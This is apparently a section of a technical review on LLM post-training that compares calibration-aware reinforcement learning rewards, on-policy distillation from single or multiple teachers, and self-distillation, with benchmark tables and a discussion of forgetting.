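CREDO appears to have a negative tax, since it is more accurate than GRPO. Most of that gain comes from weighting the answers. In a single run without the weighting, mathematics accuracy was 72.1%, close to the 71.7% of GRPO with the same random seed, and ECE was still only 0.122. Calibration neither lowered accuracy nor clearly raised it in that comparison. The gain may also depend on careful tuning, since accuracy was 75.3% at the chosen strength of the calibration loss but between 70.8% and 71.6%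 at the three other positive strengths tested.

A modest loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the user can act on the model's confidence. On the half of the mathematics questions where the model was most confident, GRPO was right 92.7% of the time, RLCR 95.2% and CREDO 98.6%. RLCR would therefore be more useful than GRPO if a person answered the other half, despite its lower overall accuracy. On the 80% of questions where the model was most confident, GRPO and RLCR were about equally accurate.

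### A combined reward with two confidences

A method from October 2026 keeps a single combined reward and tries to reduce the tax by changing what goes into it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence in its answer, a, and in its reasoning, b. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract a further penalty:

- 0.4 × (a − b)² if the answer is right
- 0.15 × b² if the answer is wrong

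The reward is meant to make the model confident in an answer only when it is also confident in its reasoning, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound. The extra penalties also encourage slight underconfidence. For an answer that is right half the time, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy and ECE on mathematics tests after training on mathematics.

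| Starting model | Plain RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 0.40 | 54.8% / 0.22 | 56.5% / 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 0.32 | 66.0% / 0.16 | 66.1% / 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% / 0.35 | 52.1% / 0.29 | 56.7% / 0.25 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC removed little of RLCR's tax on the 500 questions of MATH500, where plain RLVR scored 64%, RLCR 57% and RL-ARC 58%. RL-ARC seems to remove most of the tax when scores are averaged across tests, but the averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. RL-ARC's average is 1.7 points higher than RLCR's, and 1.3 of those points come from the 2024 AIME, where RL-ARC solved four of the 30 questions and RLCR solved two.

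RL-ARC's reward formula gives little reason to expect more. If both confidences are 10%, a right answer earns about 0.2 more than a wrong one, just as it does under RLCR. There is stronger evidence that RL-ARC improves calibration. Its ECE was lower than RLCR's for all three models, and also on unfamiliar tests of reasoning and factual knowledge (0.16 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B).

### Reinforcement learning or the combined reward?

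Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated confidence without losing accuracy. The simplest demonstrations leave the reward for answers unchanged and train a separate component to estimate confidence. Fan and colleagues added a small predictor of correctness to a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The model scored 70.2% in mathematics with an ECE of 0.106, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for plain GRPO with the same seed. Damani and colleagues trained a separate 7B model to judge the answers of their RLVR model. The judge can't change the answers, so accuracy is unaffected, and ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.07. However, this method requires running a second large model, and calibration was worse on unfamiliar tests, where ECE was 0.24.

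The combined reward is a more likely cause of the tax, because DCPO lost 3.5 points when its rewards were merged. But combining the rewards doesn't always do harm. Damani and colleagues also tried separating them on HotpotQA, by finishing plain RLVR first and then applying a calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. This version reached 62.0% accuracy, no better than RLCR's 62.1%, and its ECE was higher (0.08 against 0.03). For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, RLCR's average loss ranged from 0.6 points in Lee and Lee's tests to 3.9 in Ma and colleagues', depending on the training, the tests and the prompt.

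The best-supported explanation is that a combined reward can reduce accuracy when a model is unsure of most of its answers, because confidence then affects which reasoning the training reinforces. Researchers could test this by training one model on the same hard problems with combined and separate rewards, each with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. None of the four teams reports that comparison.

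## How can distillation replace reinforcement learning, or follow it?

A developer can train a separate model for each goal, rather than combining the goals into one reward, and then distill all of the models into a single student. Distillation can also give a small model the skills that a larger one learned through reinforcement learning, or restore abilities that later training damaged. It always requires a teacher, and reinforcement learning often produces that teacher, so the total training required depends on which models the developer already has.

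### Copying a teacher's answers

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on text generated by a teacher model. The developer usually discards answers that fail a check and trains the student on the rest. This works even when the teacher's weights are private, because it requires only text.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by Kevin Lu and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach, because the player learns who won but not which move decided the game.

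Copying a teacher's answers also takes more data for each gain as the student improves. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and the student reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. The company estimated from the trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

### Scoring the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes nothing itself. It reads the student's answer once and returns the probability it would have given each token. The training program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's, and uses the resulting score as the token's advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. This minimises the reverse KL divergence at each token:

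KL(π ‖ τ) = E[ln π(y | h) − ln τ(y | h)]

where π is the student, τ the teacher, h the prompt and everything the student has written so far, and y the next token, drawn from the student. Suppose the student is about to write "add" with probability 0.7, "multiply" with 0.2 or "divide" with 0.1, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the student writes "add", the score is ln 0.3 − ln 0.7 = −0.85. "Multiply" would get +1.10 and "divide" zero. Averaged over the student's own choices, the score is 0.7 × (−0.85) + 0.2 × 1.10 = −0.37, so the reverse KL is 0.37.

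A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is. It carries less when the outcome is predictable, for example about 0.47 bits if the student succeeds 10% of the time. A teacher that scores each token of a thousand-token answer can provide far more information. Its scores also help locate the mistake, whereas GRPO penalises even the correct early steps of a wrong answer.

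In an example from Thinking Machines, a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier reasoning. Each score covers only the next token, so the method depends on the teacher giving low scores at the point where the reasoning goes wrong.

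The scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But if the teacher is wrong, the student learns the mistake more efficiently from a thousand scores than it would from one.

### How much training it saves

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning and distillation on an 8B model that had already been trained on a teacher model's answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

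| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 90.0 | 83.3 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours. The Qwen team also concluded that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, because pass@64 rose after distillation and stayed the same after reinforcement learning. However, each competition has only 30 questions, and each rise amounts to one more question solved. The 1,800 GPU hours for distillation also don't include training the teacher.

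Thinking Machines got a similar result with its own model, using on-policy distillation to raise its AIME score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps with 77,000 prompts. The company calculated that this took a ninth of the computing power of further SFT if the teacher's answers already existed, and a thirtieth if they had to be generated. These savings are estimates because the SFT figure is an extrapolation. The calculation also assumes a 32B teacher, but the company actually used Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the student's own base model, because it worked slightly better.

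Another Thinking Machines experiment isolates the value of scoring every token. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps, and the student matched its teacher in fewer than 10. The company says distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computing power, since it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

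The student could also learn from very few prompts. It roughly matched the teacher on AIME after training on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers in each step. Reinforcement learning on one problem often teaches a model only to memorise the answer, but here the student was learning how the teacher reasons.

The teacher still needs the original 70 steps of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for a good strategy, and that a student can copy the final strategy without repeating the search. This saves a lot of computing power when a developer wants to give several models the same skill. But for a single model of the same size, training the teacher and then copying it takes more computing power than training the teacher and using it directly.

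Distillation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a larger model, Muse Spark, before reinforcement learning consistently led to better final results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

### Restoring an earlier model's behaviour

Distillation can also follow training that has caused forgetting. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. Post-training had already taught the model to follow instructions well, and to protect that ability, the company mixed in chat replies written by Qwen3-8B itself.

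| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mix of documents and chat data preserved the original IFEval score. Training only a small set of added weights didn't preserve it either, and the model learned less about the documents. The researchers then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. This recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval and raised the score on the documents by five points. The second gain may mean that the model already had some of the knowledge but had become worse at using it to answer questions. The losses here came from further training on documents, so the result doesn't show how well distillation would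 repair losses from reinforcement learning.

SFT on a model's own answers is not an adequate substitute. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer chat prompts, then trained the same model on those answers. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though the answers came from the model's own distribution. Chen and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained models on a fixed set of the models' own correct answers.

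Unlike distillation, SFT can change a student that is already identical to its teacher. Suppose both models give a token a probability of 0.5. In distillation, the token's score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0, so the student doesn't change. SFT raises the probability of whichever token is in the data. These changes would cancel out over an infinite sample, but they don't in a finite batch, so the student drifts away from the distribution that produced its training text.

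*GLM-5* (2026) applied the same remedy after reinforcement learning. The model was trained for several goals in turn, which can gradually degrade skills from earlier stages, according to the paper. The last stage of training used the final checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set.

### A teacher with extra information

If no better model exists, a developer can temporarily improve the current one by giving it extra information. Suppose a model solving a percentage problem writes "0.2" with probability 0.5 where it should write "0.12". With a worked solution in its prompt, the same model might give "0.2" a probability of 0.01, so the token would score ln 0.01 − ln 0.5 = −3.9. Training on such scores moves the model towards what it would have written with the solution in its prompt.

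Three methods from 2026 use this idea with different kinds of privileged context:

- SDFT (Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning) shows the teacher a demonstration of the task.
- OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation) shows it a reference solution to the problem.
- SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) shows it feedback on the student's own attempt, such as the error message from a failed program.

The methods also differ in what happens to the teacher's weights. In SDFT, as *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) sets it out, the teacher slowly follows the student:

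new teacher weights = α · student weights + (1 − α) · old teacher weights

If α is 0.02, for example, the teacher moves 2% of the way towards the student at each step. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the teacher in OPSD as a frozen copy of the starting model, so it can neither improve during training nor drift along with the student.

OPSD compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens, and it can use measures other than reverse KL. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) mainly uses forward KL. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) uses a symmetric measure and caps each token's contribution so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

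The reference solution may not have to be correct. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) tested this on problems for which an expert model had produced both a right and a wrong solution, and concluded that the solution does not need to be verified. If wrong solutions also help, part of the benefit must come from how the extra text changes the way the model works through a problem, rather than from the answer it reveals.

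Commercial developers use self-distillation too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 by adding a hint about the desired behaviour to the teacher's prompt. Such methods don't need a separately trained teacher, but they need a hint, demonstration, solution or piece of feedback that the model can already use. If the extra text doesn't change the teacher's probabilities, every score is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing.

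### Combining specialists in one student

By mid-2026, several large developers had begun training a specialist model for each domain and then distilling all of the specialists into one student. Hugging Face describes this as a response to skills degrading from one stage of reinforcement learning to the next.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins multi-teacher on-policy distillation by applying SFT to a base model on data from every domain. From that checkpoint, it trains separate specialists with reinforcement learning, each with its own reward and settings. It then uses the same SFT checkpoint as the student. The student answers a mixture of prompts, and the training program sends each answer to the specialist for that domain, so the mathematics specialist scores only mathematics answers.

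They compared this with other ways of combining skills on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The table gives one average for two mathematics tests (AIME 2025 and 2026) and another for two tests of instruction following. SWE-bench Verified tests whether the model can fix real software bugs. The last column is the share of the specialists' gains over the SFT checkpoint that each method kept, averaged over the three domains.

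| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | SWE-bench Verified | Gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
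| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

When a model trains on one domain after another, its scores on earlier domains can decline, and distillation is meant to solve this problem. In one three-stage run, mathematics was the second stage, and the model's mathematics score declined while it trained on software.

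Distillation had the best overall result, but its lead over joint reinforcement learning is small. The difference is 0.2 points in mathematics and 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 8 of 500 tasks, and the researchers ran the SWE-bench test only once. Distillation was much faster. In instruction following and software, it levelled off after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while joint training needed 150,000 or more. But the specialists had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 samples each, so the whole process used more training than the joint run. A clearer advantage is that teams can develop the specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to start again.

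Developers have used the method on much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek entirely replaced their mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists, each already trained with SFT and GRPO. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a merge of seven specialists, with all rewards from answer-checking programs switched off during the merge. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of five specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of two, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

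Yang, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used distillation partway through reinforcement learning. They trained a 30B model in a series of reinforcement learning stages and saw its abilities fluctuate. Some RLVR stages shortened its reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics, and training on human preferences could reduce instruction following. After the first two stages, they distilled from three checkpoints of the same model, then ran four more stages of reinforcement learning. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, from before any reinforcement learning.

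In this team's tests, 52 steps of distillation raised the model's score on difficult conversation prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF raised it to 80.7. On creative writing, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. Here too, one of the teachers had already been through RLHF.

### What the merged models lost

A merged model can score below the specialist that taught it, which means that some of the skill didn't transfer, or below its own earlier version, which is forgetting. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a 309B model from Xiaomi, reports a case of each. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the student rose from 42.5 to 45.4, but its teacher scored 51.7. On creative writing, the teacher was an earlier version of the student itself, and the student's score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

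Most of the model's other scores matched or slightly exceeded the best teacher's. But the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is too strong. Ma, Wei and colleagues' later table for the same model omits BrowseComp and creative writing. Xiaomi's standard recipe also adds ordinary rewards to the teachers' scores, so some of the gains may not come from distillation.

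*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives more detail. NVIDIA used more than ten teachers in two rounds. The table shows some of the results and the share of each teacher's lead that the student recovered.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
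| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student finished above its starting score on all eleven tests that the developers list for this stage, so these tests show no forgetting. But transfer from teacher to student was very uneven. The developers think distillation works best when the student already tries the right kind of step sometimes and needs to learn when to prefer it, as in many tasks that involve tools. The reasoning teacher had learned from many new solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the student never starts on a line of reasoning like those in the solutions, the teacher cannot give that reasoning a high score. Reinforcement learning has the same limit when a correct answer is too rare to appear in any sample.

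Smaller students also fall short of their teachers. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that its merged student scored on average about 3.2 points below the best teacher for each test, and 7.5 points below in instruction following, although it beat its mathematics teacher on AIME 2025. DeepSeek says that distillation largely avoids the losses that come with merging weights or mixed reinforcement learning, but it doesn't report scores for the separate specialists in its description of the method.

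### Why a stronger teacher can fail

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Ma, Wei and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is stronger at mathematics. After distillation, the student's average on the two AIME tests fell from 50.0% to 48.6%. With another version of the loss, which compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens instead of only the token the student wrote, the average fell to under 1%.

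The likely cause is that the student and the outside teacher write differently. At the start of training, the student's KL divergence per token was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. Much of the student's text was therefore text the outside teacher was unlikely to write, and the scores mostly penalized it without showing what to write instead. Qwen3's success with on-policy distillation is consistent with this, since its student had first learned from a teacher's answers and probably already wrote in a similar way.

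Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers had the same difficulty with teachers from different training pipelines, and reduced it by first giving the student a little SFT on the teachers' data. On GDPval, a test of office work, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with this warm-up, but only to 35.3 without it. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

The developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary because it considers single-token scores too noisy. NVIDIA found that matching the full distribution gave no improvement and did worse on some tool-use tests. In Ma, Wei and colleagues' experiment with related teachers, using single tokens kept 94% of the gains, while using the 64 most likely tokens kept 91%. Large negative scores may be part of the reason single-token scores are noisy. If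 the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the score is −8.5, and one such token can outweigh many others. The method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) limits the penalty to about −0.22 in its second round of distillation.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the student writing the text. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched on-policy distillation, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that SFT on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student. In Ma, Wei and colleagues' table, this method did well on mathematics and instruction following but kept only 65% of the gain in software, where each task takes many steps and an early mistake can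 affect every later step.

### Where the teachers come from

Distillation can replace reinforcement learning for the student, but in most of these cases the teacher was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Exceptions include NVIDIA's search teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained with SFT on examples of managing long searches, and Xiaomi's best BrowseComp teacher, which was also an SFT model. An earlier checkpoint can serve as the teacher to recover an old skill, and in self-distillation a demonstration or worked solution can replace a trained teacher.

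A student can occasionally beat its teachers, especially when several of them teach related skills, but further progress usually requires better teachers. After their first merge, Ma, Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train new mathematics and instruction-following specialists, this time starting from the merged student. After a second round of distillation, the student kept 99% of the original specialists' gains, up from 94%. The new specialists had reached 103% on the same measure, so the student again fell slightly short of its teachers.

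## Does distillation keep earlier abilities?

Qwen3-8B regained much of its lost instruction following when it was distilled from an earlier version of itself, but that teacher still had the ability. It is less clear whether a model keeps its old abilities when the teacher passes on something new. Experiments in early 2026 were encouraging, but later ones found losses, including a complete collapse.

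### New skills from demonstrations

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports the most favourable result. Its method, SDFT, gives the teacher a demonstration that the student doesn't get. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools, then to answer chemistry questions, then to answer medical questions. With SDFT, the model improved at each new skill and kept the ones it had already learned. With SFT on the same demonstrations, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next.

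They also trained the model on each skill separately and checked six older abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. SDFT was the only method that improved the new skill without a significant drop in the average of the six, although the researchers acknowledge that some loss remained. Thinking Machines' remedy, which follows SFT with distillation from the original model, recovered only part of what was lost during SFT.

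SDFT probably forgets little because its teacher stays close to the starting model. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT, so the student could learn the task with about half as much change.

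SDFT also preserved the model's long reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think normally writes about 4,600 tokens per answer on the medical task. SFT on demonstrations without reasoning shortened its answers to about 3,300 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, the answers averaged about 4,200 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

These comparisons show that a model can learn from demonstrations with much less forgetting than SFT causes. They are all with forms of supervised training, so they don't show whether distillation causes less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SDFT also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On the chemistry task, a 3B model learned less from SDFT than from SFT.

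### A slightly smaller loss than GRPO's

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench programming problems with either GRPO or SDPO, a distillation method that gives the teacher feedback such as an error message or a correct solution the model found on another attempt. They then tested the final models on tasks not included in the training.

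| Test | Starting model | SFT on the teacher's answers | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (trained) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Difficult user requests | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average of the four untrained tests | 43.5 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

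On tests outside the training task, GRPO lost an average of 1.7 points relative to the starting model, and SDPO lost 1.1. The researchers conclude that on-policy methods don't suffer from catastrophic forgetting. The average losses fit that conclusion, but the creative-writing score fell by about a fifth under both methods.

The difference between the two losses is too small to show that SDPO forgets less. On IFEval, for example, one percentage point is about five of 541 prompts. The stronger finding is that SDPO gained 20.9 points on the trained task, compared with 13.3 for GRPO, without losing more elsewhere. But the comparison covers only one kind of training task, and the set contains only 131 problems.

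### Four subjects in a row

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of the same two methods in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that already reasons at length, on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Each stage lasted 50 steps, except programming, which lasted 20. In one SDPO run the teacher stayed fixed as the starting model, and in the other it moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step. The table gives the average score on ten tests after each stage.

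| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | under 0.1 |
| Programming | 69.9 | 52.6 | under 0.1 |

GRPO improved the average score at every stage. SDPO with a fixed teacher kept up for two stages, but its average then fell well below the starting model's. Its score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after mathematics training, then fell to 34.4% by the end.

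Some of this damage came from a failure to learn rather than from forgetting. When the researchers trained the starting model on tool use alone, SDPO raised its tool-use score from 48.9% to 55.5%. When they trained on the tasks in sequence, the score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% during the tool-use stage, then to 9.9% after training on programming.

With the moving teacher, the model endlessly repeated the formatting command that marks a final answer in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. The student writes the command often, the teacher scores it highly because it is partly a copy of the student, and the student then writes it more often. The collapse happened when training moved to tool use, where answers have a different format. Ignoring the teacher's scores on a random 75% of tokens only made the collapse less severe, leaving an average of 23.5% after the third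 stage.

SDPO looks much better after one stage. The next table shows the average change on the eight tests outside the trained subject, calculated from the published scores.

| Trained on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| Science | +0.8 | +5.8 |
| Tool use | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| Programming | +0.3 | +3.1 |

Some of these gains may not reflect new ability. Half of the 5.8-point gain after science training comes from AIME, where the score rose by 23 points. The researchers capped answers at 14,336 tokens during training. If the tests had a similar cap, a method that shortens a model's reasoning would raise its score just because more answers would finish. SDPO also lowered the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, whichever subject it trained on.

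The larger problem with the comparison is the size of the updates. The SDPO runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and 256 answers per step, while the GRPO runs used 0.000001 and 64 answers. Wang and colleagues took the learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, so they are sensible for each method, but GRPO may have kept more of the model's earlier abilities partly because each step changed the model less. GRPO did still learn, since its final AIME score of 57.3% was higher than SDPO's best.

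SDPO's result also varied with the model. With SDPO, Olmo-3-7B-Think averaged 45.6% after the four stages, close to its starting average of 46.0%, while GRPO raised it to 59.9%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average fell from 51.6% to 34.9% after training on mathematics alone. Its general-knowledge score dropped to 3%, far below chance on a multiple-choice test, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form the grading software could read.

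Averaging weights, the remedy that Lin and colleagues recommended for RLHF, recovered some of the loss. An equal average of the weights from before and after SDPO's mathematics training raised the GPQA score from 58.7% to 62.3% and the score on a logic test from 74.5% to 76.4%, but lowered the AIME score from 56.4% to 51.7%.

### A theory of the extra distance

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for SDPO's losses. Shenfeld and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning tends towards the successful policy closest to the starting model. A teacher that has been given a particular solution may instead pull the student towards it, even if other solutions are equally good.

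The model in the earlier example gives two correct answers, A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. The nearest policy that is right 90% of the time keeps A and B in proportion, at 72% and 18%, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.37. If the solution in the teacher's prompt uses B, the teacher might instead answer A 18% of the time and B 72% of the time. That policy is equally accurate, but its divergence from the original model is 1.12. By the theorem, the excess, here 0.75, always equals the KL divergence of the teacher's policy from the nearest policy. In a language model, this divergence is a sum over all the tokens of an answer.

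The result holds if the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly, which real training doesn't guarantee. More importantly, the only property of the teacher that the proof uses is its success rate, so the same equation applies to any policy, including the final policy of a GRPO run. The result shows that a better-informed teacher doesn't necessarily lead to the nearest solution, but it doesn't show that SDPO ends up farther away than GRPO.

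Wang and colleagues assume that a model forgets more the farther training moves it from the original. They base this on an empirical law proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues, which holds only loosely for language models. They also measured the trained weights, and the results support the idea that SDPO moved the model farther, but the higher learning rate would also do that.

### When the teacher has seen the solution

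Self-distillation can also damage the ability it is supposed to improve. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a varied set of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems. GRPO raised its score on the 2024 AIME slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with a fixed teacher that saw full solutions lowered it by about 40%.

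To look for the cause, the researchers examined how the model writes when it already has a solution. They gave it different amounts of help on 100 problems that it usually got wrong, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
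| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A teacher model that can see the solution has little reason for uncertainty, so it gives low scores to the student's hesitation. The student learns to write confidently without the information that justified the teacher's confidence. On hard problems, it is then less likely to notice a mistake and backtrack.

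A simpler experiment supports this. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either without help or with the full solution in view. Training on the answers written without help lowered the model's AIME score only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on those written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered the score on the easier MATH500 from 92.2% to 65.5%, even though these answers were also correct.

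The two sets of answers differed greatly in length as well as doubt, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expressing doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which four models were fine-tuned on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four got worse on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's score fell from 50% to 30%, or from 15 questions to 9. The other three models each answered two to four fewer questions correctly, which could be chance for any one of them.

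Hübotter and colleagues had seen the same change in style and considered it an improvement. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO produced 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and a remark that it was going in circles, and got the answer wrong. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that chemistry training covers a narrow range of questions, so the model can learn to reach the answer directly, whereas problems in competition mathematics are often unlike those in training.

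The *Denser ≠ Better* results fit this account. SDPO's gain on AIME in that study came from runs in which the teacher scored only the final answer. When the teacher also scored the reasoning, the AIME score after mathematics training was 38.1% instead of 56.4%. In tool use, where reasoning is short and follows a set pattern, scoring it improved the result on a separate tool-use test from 76.0% to 80.6%.

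### Why the four studies disagree

The table compares the main features of the four studies.

| Study | Training | Teacher's weights | Effect on existing abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* | Three skills in turn | Slowly follow the student | Little loss, far less than SFT |
| Hübotter and colleagues | One set of programming problems | Slowly follow the student | Small loss, similar to GRPO's |
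| Wang and colleagues | Four subjects in turn | Fixed, or moving 5% a step | Large loss or collapse in later stages |
| Kim and colleagues | Varied mathematics | Fixed | Large loss in competition mathematics |

The teacher's update rate explains the worst result. When the teacher moves 5% of the way toward the student at each step, its original weights make up only 8% of it after 50 steps. It is then nearly a copy of the student and can't correct bad behavior the student has learned. At 1% a step, the original weights still make up 61%. After training on mathematics alone, the AIME score was 56.0% with the 1% rate and 34.4% with the 5% rate. Wang and colleagues also tried updating the teacher only every ten steps, by an equivalent amount, and the AIME score was 55.0%. Updating the teacher at every step therefore seems to do more harm than making the same total change in less frequent updates.

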